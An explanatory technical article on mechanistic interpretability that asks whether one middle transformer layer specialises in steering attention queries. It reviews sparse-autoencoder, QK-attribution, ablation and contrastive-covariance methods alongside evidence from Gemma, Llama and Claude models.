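# Does a single transformer layer specialise in routing attention?

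## What it would mean for one layer to route attention

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most of its computation deals with one token position at a time. Information moves between positions only through attention, which sets how much each earlier position contributes to a given position. These proportions depend on the text, so a property represented at one position, such as "the question asks for a fruit", can change which earlier words the later parts of the network draw on. It remains unsettled whether one layer in the middle of the network specialises in this kind of influence, whether smaller units spread over several layers do, or whether every layer contributes.

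### The residual stream, heads and features

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most later work uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (a learned list of numbers for that token). Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms the vector at each position without using the others. Both parts read from the stream and add their results to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. A contribution persists until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The paper's experiments used toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but this description holds at any depth.

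The attention block consists of heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. From the stream vector $x$ at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors:

$$q = xW_Q, \qquad k = xW_K, \qquad v = xW_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value, and training fixes the three matrices. Roughly, the query at a position expresses what the head looks for from there, the key expresses what a position offers as a match, and the value is what the head copies if it attends there. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $i$ (which may be $t$ itself or any earlier position) gives the pre-softmax score:

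$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

Finally the head adds $\sum_i a_{t,i}\, v_i W_O$ to the stream at position $t$, where $W_O$ is its output matrix. (The formulas leave out the rescaling that precedes each read, and the encoding of word order.)

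Softmax makes the attention a word receives depend on how its score compares with the other words' scores. Suppose a head compares five words, one with a score of 3 and the others with 0. The first word gets about 83 per cent of the attention. Adding 10 to all five scores leaves the attention unchanged. If the other four scores rise from 0 to 3 instead, the first word's share falls to 20 per cent, even though its own score is still 3.

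Single coordinates of the stream rarely stand for anything recognisable, so researchers look for features instead: directions in the stream that stand for some property and are active on few inputs. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a stream vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

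Each $z_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is, and most are zero on any given input. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction the feature contributes, and $b$ is a constant. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that a feature has both an encoder vector, which determines when it switches on, and a decoder vector, which determines what it then does. The dictionaries they examined had 16,384 features per layer for Google's Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 per layer for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

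Features are useful here because the query and key are both linear functions of the residual stream, so an active feature adds its own term to both. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to break a pre-softmax score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the querying position and one at the attended position, plus terms for constants and for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

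### Finding the fruit

A prompt lists some options (Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen), asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". A model should continue with "Peach". In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) worked out how the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B does this.

By the middle of the network, the residual stream at the final colon carries the condition "is a fruit", and the stream at each item carries information about that item. Certain heads compute a query from the condition and a key from each item's information. The key at "Peach" matches the query best, so the heads attend mostly to "Peach", and the model then answers "Peach".

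Attention to the right word could still be a by-product, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tested it by patching, which replaces a component's contribution with the one it had on another input. They saved the query vectors from a prompt asking for a fruit and pasted them into a run on a different list, where the question asked for, say, a vehicle. The heads' attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list, and in 86 per cent of test prompts the model ranked that fruit highest among the items. The patch still worked 80 per cent of the time when the original list contained no fruit, so the query carried the condition rather than the old answer ("plum", for instance), which could also have drawn attention to a similar item.

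### Three things people call routing

"Routing" is a loose term. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a study of a Sudoku-solving transformer, has a section on "mid-layer routing" that covers which parts of the grid the middle heads attend to and what those heads write. Older terms from Elhage and colleagues are more precise. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that an earlier layer's output can enter a later head through its query matrix (Q-composition), its key matrix (K-composition) or its value matrix (V-composition).

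In the fruit example, the query changes at the colon. This alters what the head looks for from that position without changing the listed items. Kamath and colleagues found a similar case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a French prompt meaning "the opposite of 'small' is". Features for "opposite" act on the query side of a limited set of heads, and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to output synonyms of "small".

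Changing a position's key alters how strongly the position attracts attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues left the pasted fruit query in place and swapped the fruit's key with that of an unrelated object. The model then chose the unrelated object in 432 of 552 cases. Keys also direct attention when nobody intervenes on the model. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features active on the right option. These features made its key attract attention from heads whose queries had a standing bias towards correct answers.

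If the question comes before the list, Llama-3.3-70B can check each item as it reads the list and store a mark on those that fit. Its accuracy is 99.3 per cent in either order. When Sen Sharma and colleagues erased the marks by replacing each item's stream vectors with ones from a neutral text, accuracy fell to 46 per cent with the question first, but only to 96 per cent with the question last. So the same behaviour on the same list can depend heavily on a query that carries the condition, or hardly at all, depending on where the question is placed.

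Changing the value changes what the head copies, but not where it attends. A head that attends to "Peach" copies from the stream at that position, including anything earlier layers have added there. Likewise, a middle-layer head in the Sudoku model that attends to a cell reads everything accumulated at that cell's position, which by then includes much more than the digit.

Only the first of these effects, on the query, is query steering, which is what the claim about a specialised layer concerns. Deleting a layer's entire output removes its contribution to queries, keys and values together, at every position. If this severely disrupts attention, the experiment shows that the layer matters to attention, but not whether it acts through queries, keys or values.

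### The layer that writes and the layer that reads

When a feature steers a query, one layer (the writing layer) has added it to the residual stream, and a head in a later layer (the reading layer) picks it up through its query matrix. The two layers need not be adjacent. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying the output matrix of any layer by the query matrix of any later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which directly connect the two layers however many lie between them.

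A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, shows why the definition of a routing layer matters. The circuit helps the model finish a sentence with the right one of two names. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured how far the directions that one head writes overlap with the directions that another head's query reads. They found strong links from a head in layer 8 to one head in layer 9 and two in layer 10, which agrees with earlier experiments on the same circuit. The routing layer could defensibly be layer 8, where the steering information enters the stream, or layers 9 and 10, where attention moves. Two researchers could therefore report different routing layers even if they agreed about everything in the model.

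The single-layer claim therefore has two versions. In the writing version, one layer adds most of the features that steer queries anywhere later in the network. In the reading version, one layer contains most of the heads whose queries respond to such features. Either version could be true without the other, since heads in twenty later layers could use the features that one layer writes, and a layer with most of the reading heads could draw on features from every layer before it.

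SAEs complicate this further by adding a third layer number. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 20 decomposes the whole sum at that point, so a feature in its dictionary may have entered the stream at layer 20 or at layer 5. Liu and Deng pair the features after each layer only with the heads of the next layer, and they acknowledge that they would miss features kept in the stream for later use. A peak "at layer 20" in such data is therefore fairly direct evidence about how the heads of layer 21 read, but much weaker evidence about where the features came from.

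### How strong is the claim?

"A middle layer specialises in query steering" can also be a stronger or weaker claim. On the strongest reading, one layer does most of the model's query steering and little else. On a more moderate reading, a narrow band of middle layers does most of it. On the weakest, middle layers do somewhat more of it than the rest.

The figures here are invented to illustrate the scale of each claim. If every layer in a 40-layer model contributed equally to routing attention, each would account for 2.5 per cent of the total. The strongest claim requires a single layer to account for more than half. The band claim requires, say, five adjacent layers to account for more than half between them. The weakest claim would be true if the middle third of layers accounted for 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under an even spread.

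| Claim | What the weights should show | What ablation should show | What other models should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer does most query steering and little else | A spike at one depth and almost nothing elsewhere; little direct effect of that layer on the output words | Removing the layer's effect on queries disrupts attention across many tasks; removing any other layer's effect barely matters | Such a layer in every comparable model, at a similar relative depth |
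| A narrow band of middle layers does most of it | A hump a few layers wide, with steep sides | Removing the whole band does severe harm; an equally wide band elsewhere does little | A band at a similar relative depth, though its edges may move |
| Middle layers do somewhat more | A low hump on a floor well above zero | Harm at every depth, on average greater in the middle | A hump whose height and place vary with architecture and training |

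Ablation, in the third column, means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The words "and little else" are perhaps the easiest part of the table to test, at least for the writing version. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one runs a model once, records every head's attention pattern, and then runs it again with those patterns frozen. If a layer mattered only because it steered later queries, deleting its output on the second run would barely hurt performance, because the later heads would attend to the right places anyway. A large drop in performance would mean that the layer also supplies content the model uses.

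A weak result from removing one layer is harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads to change one simple completion in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they hadn't intervened on, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. So a layer could do most of the attention routing in normal operation even if removing it has little effect. The band claim already allows for this compensation, which makes it more plausible than the strongest claim but also harder to refute.

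No published paper appears to defend outright the strongest claim, that one layer does the routing. It is a conjecture that depth profiles suggest. For instance, Liu and Deng report that features interact most strongly with the next layer's attention in the middle layers. They do not conclude that one layer does the routing, and they found features with specialised attention roles at every depth they examined.

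### Heads, or every layer

On the head view, the specialists are individual heads spread over several layers, not whole layers. In the fruit task, Sen Sharma and colleagues identified 79 heads in Llama-3.3-70B, fewer than 2 per cent of the model's total. Most are between layers 30 and 55, which works out to about three of the 64 heads in each of those layers. If the head view is right, removing the few specialised heads from several layers should do great harm, while removing the same number of their neighbours should do almost none. Weights can also support this view. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues identify a single head in layer 4 as a hub, but its many strong links run into the keys of later heads, so it is poor evidence about query steering. A head that seems specialised on a single task may also look less so on ordinary text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based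 Language Models* (2024) reports a feature-by-feature study of GPT-2 small, a small and old model, in which most heads did several jobs and only around 10 per cent did only one.

On the distributed view, query steering happens at all depths, to varying degrees. The architecture makes this a natural default, because every layer writes to a stream that all later heads can read, and nothing in the design reserves queries for the output of any particular layer. The distributed view allows steering to be strongest in the middle layers, so it differs from the weakest form of the layer claim only over the word "specialised". It rules out any one layer or narrow band whose removal would end query steering in general. It is also compatible with much of the head view, since different tasks could rely on different specialised heads, some early and some late, which together would produce steering at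 every depth.

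## How a feature's effect on attention is measured

The three views differ about where in the network query steering happens, so testing them takes some way of measuring how much a feature steers a head. Consider a head at the end of a sentence that compares just two earlier words. Their scores are equal, so each word gets half of the attention. A feature then switches on at the end of the sentence and changes the query there, which raises the score of one word by 3 and the score of the other by 1. The share of the favoured word becomes

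$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} \approx 0.88$$

and attention moves from 50/50 to about 88/12. Only the gap of 2 matters: a feature that added 2 to the favoured word and 0 to the other would have the same effect.

The effect on attention also depends on the starting scores. If the favoured word had already led by 6, it would have held 99.75 per cent of the attention, and the same feature would have raised that to 99.97 per cent. An identical change in scores can therefore move more than a third of a head's attention or almost none of it. So it matters whether researchers measure what a feature could add to scores, what it does add on a particular text, or how far attention moves when they remove the feature.

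### Reading the effect from the weights

Liu and Deng measure what a feature could add, and they need no text to do it. They start with feature $i$ from the SAE after layer $L$ and take its decoder vector $d_i$. They pass this vector through the normalisation step that comes before attention in layer $L+1$, and then multiply it by the query matrix of one head in that layer. They do the same for a feature $j$ with the head's key matrix:

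$$q_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_Q, \qquad k_j = \mathrm{Norm}(d_j)\,W_K$$

Here $q_i$ is the push that feature $i$ gives to the head's query, and $k_j$ is the push that feature $j$ gives to a key. Their scaled dot product is the score between the two features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's query vector. Suppose $i$ stands for "the question asks for a fruit" and $j$ for "this word names a fruit". If $s_{ij}$ is large and positive in some head, that head will tend to attend from a position where $i$ is active to an earlier one where $j$ is active. If it is negative, the head will tend to look elsewhere.

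The calculation covers every pair of features, which makes about 268 million scores for each head in Gemma-2-9B and over a billion in Llama-3.1-8B.

A raw score does not show whether a key would win. Liu and Deng therefore apply the softmax to each row of the table, as if feature $i$ were choosing among all the features in the dictionary. They call the resulting weights $a_{ij}$ simulated attention, and these yield the two definitions that the later evidence relies on. A feature $i$ is a **query specialist** if, in at least one head, its ten largest simulated attention weights add up to more than 0.95:

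$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } 10} a_{ij} > 0.95$$

A feature $j$ is a **key hub** if, in at least one head, the ten largest weights it receives from query features average more than 0.25:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 10} a_{ij} > 0.25$$

The threshold for counting as a query specialist is high. If a feature spread its attention evenly over the 16,384 features in a Gemma-2-9B dictionary, its top ten would hold 0.06 per cent. For ten keys with equal scores to hold 95 per cent, each would have to score about 10.3 higher than the other keys, assuming those also had equal scores. In a real text of 100 tokens, ten positions would need to score only about 5.1 higher than the rest to hold the same share.

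The thresholds differ because the softmax treats queries and keys differently. Each query feature's attention sums to one, so we can measure how concentrated it is. The attention a key feature receives has no fixed total, because each query's attention is normalised separately. For key hubs, choosing the mean over the sum makes no difference, since the mean of ten numbers is their sum divided by ten. Liu and Deng justify the mean by arguing that one query could inflate a sum, but it would inflate the mean in the same proportion. The threshold excludes one-query hubs because an average of 0.25 requires a total of 2.5, and no query can give more than 1, so at least three have to contribute. Only the query specialist is directly relevant to query steering.

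To get a figure for a whole layer, Liu and Deng average each query feature's raw scores over all keys, then add up these averages for each head. This figure peaks in the middle layers. It does not measure gaps between keys, because a feature that adds 3 to one key's score and 1 to another's has the same average as one that adds 2 to both and so leaves attention between them unchanged. To compare groups of features, they instead take each feature's ten highest raw scores in each head and add them up across all heads.

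All of these numbers measure a potential effect on attention. A pair of features can have a very high score and never affect attention, because the two never occur in the same text or occur in the wrong order. The score is also calculated with a standard strength for each feature, whereas in real text a feature can be barely active or very active. Applying the normalisation step to one decoder vector alone is an approximation, because the running model rescales the whole stream vector.

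Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tested whether using some text as well as the weights helps to identify which feature pairs matter in GPT-2 small. They trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention head and tried to predict, from pairs of input features, when each output feature would be active. They ranked up to 10,000 candidate pairs per output feature in two ways. One ranking used only the weights. The other used a small sample of text to estimate how much the output feature would respond if a pair's score changed slightly. The ranking with text caught more of the cases where the output feature was active, and needed fewer pairs, but it also produced more false positives. The weights alone were therefore enough to find useful pairs in this small, old model, though not quite the same ones that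 mattered on text. The comparison isn't a pure test of query steering, because the rankings also took into account what a head copies.

### Splitting a score on one prompt

Kamath and colleagues start instead from a text that the model has processed. Their way of breaking up a score, introduced above, is called QK attribution (Q for query, K for key). For a querying position $t$ and an attended position $u$, it starts from the SAE's sum for the stream at each position, with feature activities $z_i(t)$ that depend on the position and an added error term $e_t$:

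$$x_t = b + \sum_i z_i(t)\, d_i + e_t$$

Putting this expression into the query, and the matching one for $x_u$ into the key, and then multiplying out gives

$$s_{t,u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big(\sum_i\sum_j z_i(t)\,z_j(u)\; q_i\cdot k_j \;+\; \sum_i z_i(t)\; q_i\cdot k_b \;+\; \sum_j z_j(u)\; q_b\cdot k_j \;+\; q_b\cdot k_b\Big) + \varepsilon_{t,u}$$

The vectors $q_b$ and $k_b$ are the constant $b$'s contributions to the query and the key, and $\varepsilon_{t,u}$ is the sum of all products that involve an error. The terms add up exactly to the score if a linear approximation fitted to the text at hand replaces the normalisation step. The double sum contains the same products $q_i \cdot k_j$ as the weight method, but each is multiplied by the activations of both features, so a pair contributes nothing if either feature is inactive.

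Any term in the expansion that adds the same amount to the score of every attended position cancels in the softmax, so it can't count as query steering.

| Part of the score | Can it move attention between positions? | Is it query steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature with key feature | Yes | Yes |
| Query feature with key constant | No, it is the same for every attended position | No |
| Query constant with key feature | Yes | No, it is a standing preference of the head |
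| Query constant with key constant | No | No |
| Products that involve an SAE error | Yes, if the error is on the key side or meets a key feature | Unknown, because no named feature accounts for the whole product |

This holds exactly only for a simplified attention layer. Many current models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so even the constants can favour some distances over others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this positional information influences scores without being in the residual stream, but they expect the basic approach to carry over.

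In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, yes or no. The model answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow" in the question, it answers "No". The researchers traced the answer back through the features that led to it and found that different heads carried the information in the two cases. They call these concordance heads and discordance heads. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

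They then split these heads' attention scores from the colour word to "banana" into contributions from pairs of features. In both groups, the main contributions came from colour features in the query paired with banana features in the key. Pairing yellow with banana raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while pairing red with banana did the opposite. The same query feature therefore has opposite effects in different heads, which a single figure for how much "yellow" steers attention would not show.

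The attribution is only a calculation, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the model. In the prompt with "yellow", they weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one, changing only the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This is unusually direct evidence that queries steer attention, since the keys and values did not change. The same heads appeared to play a similar role in sums. When the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23, query features for numbers five apart interacted with a key feature for "5".

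Most attention scores have more than one source. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" matched key features for "the token after Mary", and query features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched key features of the same kind. Cross-pairings, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, contributed little. The head therefore combined at least two independent matches, and the researchers write that even this description greatly simplifies what they saw.

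*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) provides a partial check on the method using a different model, one with sparse attention that has to name the opposite of "large". Five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80 per cent of the total attribution from features for "large" to the answer "small". Features for bracketed tokens at the last position mostly shaped the queries, while features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. The paper presents this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues, but the agreement seems fairly loose, because the "opposite" features acted on the key side here and on the query side when Haiku did much the same task.

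The main weakness of QK attribution is that it explains attention scores rather than attention itself. In the two-word example, it would credit the feature with adding 3 to the favoured word's score, but the shift in attention also depends on the 1 that the feature adds to the other word's score. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but someone has to check them by hand to find which competing position mattered. Such competition seems to be common. Friedman and colleagues illustrate it with a head that promotes "English" when "speaks" follows the name of a Canadian city. If the city is Montreal, a stronger match can draw attention away and suppress "English". They found such distractors even in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

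The SAE's errors also limit this measurement. If the SAE misses the property that steers a query, that property's effect goes into the error term $\varepsilon_{t,u}$ and can't be attributed to a named feature. A large error term on some prompt shows only that this dictionary lacks the relevant features, which may still have been steering the head.

### Taking the feature away

To find out what a feature causes, one can remove it and see how attention changes. Liu and Deng run the model on a text where the feature is active and record the attention row of one head, meaning the weights it gives to each available position. They then set the feature's activity to zero, which amounts to subtracting its contribution from the stream:

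$$x' = x - z_i\, d_i$$

Everything else at that point stays in place, including the SAE's error. The next layer computes its attention from the altered stream, and the new attention row is compared with the old one.

To express the difference in one number they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $a_u$ is the attention that position $u$ received originally and $a'_u$ the attention it receives after the removal, then

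$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a \,\|\, a') = \sum_u a_u \ln\frac{a_u}{a'_u}$$

It is zero if the two rows are identical and positive otherwise. In the two-word example, removing the feature takes the row from 88/12 back to 50/50, and the divergence is

$$0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{0.50} + 0.12 \ln\frac{0.12}{0.50} \approx 0.33$$

Swapping the two rows would give a divergence of about 0.43, so their order matters. If the favoured word already led by 6, removing the same feature would change the scores by the same amount but give a divergence close to zero.

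Liu and Deng use Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, to find the text that activates each query specialist most strongly. They cut the text off at the token where the feature peaks, so the feature acts on the last position, and examine the head in which it scored highest as a specialist. They sample up to 100 of these features per layer, from eight layers of Gemma-2-9B (layers 5 to 40) and ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B (layers 10 to 30), so the test covers little of Llama's first third.

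Removing anything from the stream is likely to disturb attention a little, so a raw divergence is hard to interpret. Liu and Deng therefore pair each specialist with a control feature from the same layer that is neither a query specialist nor a key hub in any head. The control's decoder vector is within 5 per cent of the specialist's in length, and the control is active at the same position in the same text. Matching the text and position matters because some attention rows are much easier to move than others. Matching the decoder length is meant to make the two removals similar in size.

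The intervention subtracts $z_i d_i$, whose length depends on how active the feature is as well as on its decoder vector. Liu and Deng chose text where the specialist is at its peak, whereas the control only has to be active, so the intervention can subtract more for the specialist even if the two decoder vectors are equally long. This could matter a good deal because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in scores. Suppose a second feature pointed in the same direction as the one in the two-word example but was only a tenth as active. It would add 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 3 and 1, and removing it would give a divergence of about 0.005, which is 66 times smaller. Liu and Deng report that the effect of specialists typically exceeds that of controls by a factor of about 100, so differences in activity could explain some of this gap. Matching features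 on $z_i$ times the length of $d_i$ would show how much.

The subtraction alters the key at the last position as well as the query, because it changes the stream there before the head computes either. Since a position can attend to itself, a small part of the change in the row may come from that key. The banana experiment avoided this problem by changing only the heads' query input.

For key hubs, Liu and Deng have to keep the rest of the text, because a key matters only if later positions can attend to it. They remove the hub at its position $p$ and average the change in attention over the set $Q$ of later positions:

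$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q}\left(a_{t,p} - a'_{t,p}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is an average over typically 50 to 80 later positions, so it is small even if a few of them respond strongly. It can't be compared with the KL figures for query specialists, which describe a single row.

An intervention of this kind supports the causal claim that, on this text, the feature changed where the head attended. The weights and the attribution cannot support that claim alone. The claim is narrow, though, because Liu and Deng test each feature where it is most active, in the head where they expect the largest effect, and only in the next layer. They also do not measure whether the shift in attention changed the model's output. Kamath and colleagues measured that in the banana case, but for a handful of features on a few prompts rather than for hundreds of features across the network's layers.

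### Dictionaries for queries and keys

All three methods depend on SAEs trained to reconstruct the residual stream. A particular head doesn't use much of the information in a residual stream vector, but the SAE still needs features to represent all of it. The SAE may also split something the head uses as a unit into several features, or merge things the head distinguishes into one. An alternative is to train dictionaries directly on queries and keys.

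In the bilinear version, two small networks read the same stream. One produces the head's queries and the other its keys, each from a few active features. The score is bilinear because it is linear in the query and in the key separately. The networks are trained together to reproduce the model's attention pattern, so they can leave out anything that has no effect on it. The table of feature pairs is still very large, so a second round of training applies a mask to it, with a penalty for every pair kept, leaving only the pairs needed to reproduce the attention. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that used a learned mask of this kind to make QK attributions sparse. This method is useful for measuring query steering because the remaining pairs are by construction ones that matter after the softmax. However, every layer needs its own dictionaries, and a feature in one layer's query dictionary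 has no automatic counterpart in another's, which makes it harder to follow a feature from the layer that writes it to the heads that read it.

A crosscoder addresses the problem of matching features across layers. It is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once from one shared set of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses one mainly to study MLPs in small models that write children's stories. It also includes an initial breakdown of attention by features, in which the interactions were sparse. Relying on this result for larger models would be premature.

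It is also possible to do without a trained dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a property that they already suspect a head of using. They collect many queries and keys from the head and sort the pairs into those where the property matches (+) and those where it doesn't (−). Then they average the product of query and key in each group and subtract:

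$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^{\top} \mid +\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^{\top} \mid -\,]$$

If the two groups differ only in the property, $\Delta C$ is the part of the interaction that depends on it. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, then gives the directions in the query and the key that carry this part, and their number. The researchers first tried this on single heads trained on an artificial task, where they knew the right answer. The method found the correct number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate.

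They then applied it to heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including heads that pick out list items of a requested category, as in the fruit example. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, needed just one direction in the query and one in the key. To test this, the researchers swapped the category part of two items' keys, one from the requested category and one from another. Much of the attention moved from the first item to the second, far more than when they swapped random directions. Not all of it moved, so the heads must also respond to something that these five directions leave out.

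Another experiment shows how the method can divide up a score. The prompt says which object is in which box and then asks, for instance, where the jam is. A head could find the right box by the jam's place in the list or by the word "jam" itself. The researchers isolated the directions for both and split the query into three parts:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{word}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

Multiplying each part by the keys splits the scores in the same way, and the last part shows how much remains unexplained. In one head that Lee and colleagues examined, the word contributed more than the order, but they caution that this may only reflect the word having more directions (nine or ten, compared with two or three). If the two sets of directions overlap, the result also depends on which set one removes first.

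This method avoids the errors of an SAE, but it works only for properties that someone has thought to test, so it cannot count all the features that steer queries in a layer. Because it starts from the finished query, it can help locate the layers where heads read a property, but not the layer that wrote the property into the stream.

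## The case for a specialised middle layer

Most of the support for a specialised middle layer comes from layer totals, which Liu and Deng calculate from the weights by adding up average raw scores between features. A layer's total is positive if features at the querying position raise scores on average, and negative if they lower them.

In Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, the total is negative in the early layers, strongly positive in the middle ones and negative again in the late ones. Liu and Deng take this as a sign that middle-layer features are set up to interact strongly with the next layer's queries and keys.

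Llama-3.1-8B looks different at first, because its totals are negative at almost every depth. But softmax ignores any amount that all the scores share, so a negative total doesn't mean that a layer's attention is weak or broken. In absolute size, Llama's totals are low in the early layers, highest in the middle and moderate towards the end, and Liu and Deng conclude that both model families follow the same rhythm. (For the same reason, a high peak need not mean that much attention moves.)

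A supporter of the single-layer view can reasonably cite this agreement as evidence. Two companies built the models, and different research groups trained the SAEs, yet the totals are largest in the same part of the network. But all three profiles come from the same formula, so a flaw in it would affect all of them. The peak also covers several layers, and Liu and Deng don't single out any one of them.

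### Fewer features that stand for words

If middle-layer features mostly steer attention, fewer of them should act directly on the model's choice of the next word. Liu and Deng also measure this. They multiply a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and look at the ten tokens the feature promotes most. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, these include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". A feature counts as tied to tokens if its top tokens are spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

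About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models pass all three tests. The share is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end, roughly the reverse of the attention profile. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the U-shape remained when Liu and Deng made them much stricter or much looser.

A feature that promotes no recognisable group of words must affect the output by some other path. Attention is an obvious candidate, though the feature could equally be an input to a later MLP. Liu and Deng therefore compared features with and without a link to tokens in each layer, using the sum of each feature's highest attention scores as a query. In Gemma, the features without a link had higher sums on average in most layers, and they were much more common among the highest sums overall. The two groups still overlapped a good deal, with many of the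 linked features also having high sums.

Llama fits this pattern less neatly. Features that promote output tokens are almost absent at the start and make up more than half of the dictionary at the final layer. A separate comparison of features' encoder vectors with the token embeddings shows many features that recognise input tokens in the first layers and almost none after the first third. Each kind makes up less than 1 per cent of the dictionary around layer 11 of 32. Llama therefore also has a stretch with few features linked to tokens, but it starts about a third of the way through, and the share of output features rises from there. In the early layers, features that recognise input tokens can also have higher attention scores than the rest, so the lack of a link to tokens does not reliably show that a feature steers attention.

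Some evidence also bears on the strongest version of the claim, which requires middle layers to do "little else". Liu and Deng removed token-tied features from Gemma-2-9B one at a time and measured how far the score of each feature's top token moved. The median change was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. Layer 20, almost exactly halfway through the model, had the smallest effect of the eight layers they tested. But 0.8 is about 20 times the effect of removing a comparable feature that isn't tied to a token, so some features in the middle of the network clearly act on the output words.

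### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) provides the best single case among interventions on running models. It studied how a model registers whether it has any information about a person or thing.

They collected tens of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked the model for facts about each, such as the director of a film. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for SAE features active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. To find features that work across categories, they scored each one by how well it separated known from unknown names in its worst category. One such feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on invented players and on altered film titles such as "20 Angry Men".

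The separation improves with depth until about layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and then levels off. The researchers say the best features are in the middle layers, and they found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The plateau may mean that the information has entered the residual stream by layer 9 and stays there. If so, a feature found at a later layer may have been written earlier.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested how the features affect attention. Earlier work had shown that certain late heads attend from the end of a prompt to the name and copy facts about it. Two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B are in layers 18 and 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the layer 20 head promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to a name when the model can give correct facts about it.

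The intervention adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the stream at the last token of the name:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

with $\alpha = 100$ in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. When the researchers added the "unknown" feature to a name that the model knew, the fact-extracting heads attended less to it. Adding the "known" feature to an unknown name had the opposite effect. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with ten random SAE features from the same layer at the same strength, over 100 prompts, and averaged the change in attention across all later heads.

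| Model | Layers of the three best "known" features | Layers of the three best "unknown" features | Random features that the best "known" feature beat | Random features that the best "unknown" feature beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 13, 13, 13 | 15, 9, 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 22, 33, 30 | 21, 22, 24 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 13, 12, 11 | 15, 10, 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

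"Beat" here means a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the best "unknown" feature beat only one of the ten random features, although the second-best beat nine.

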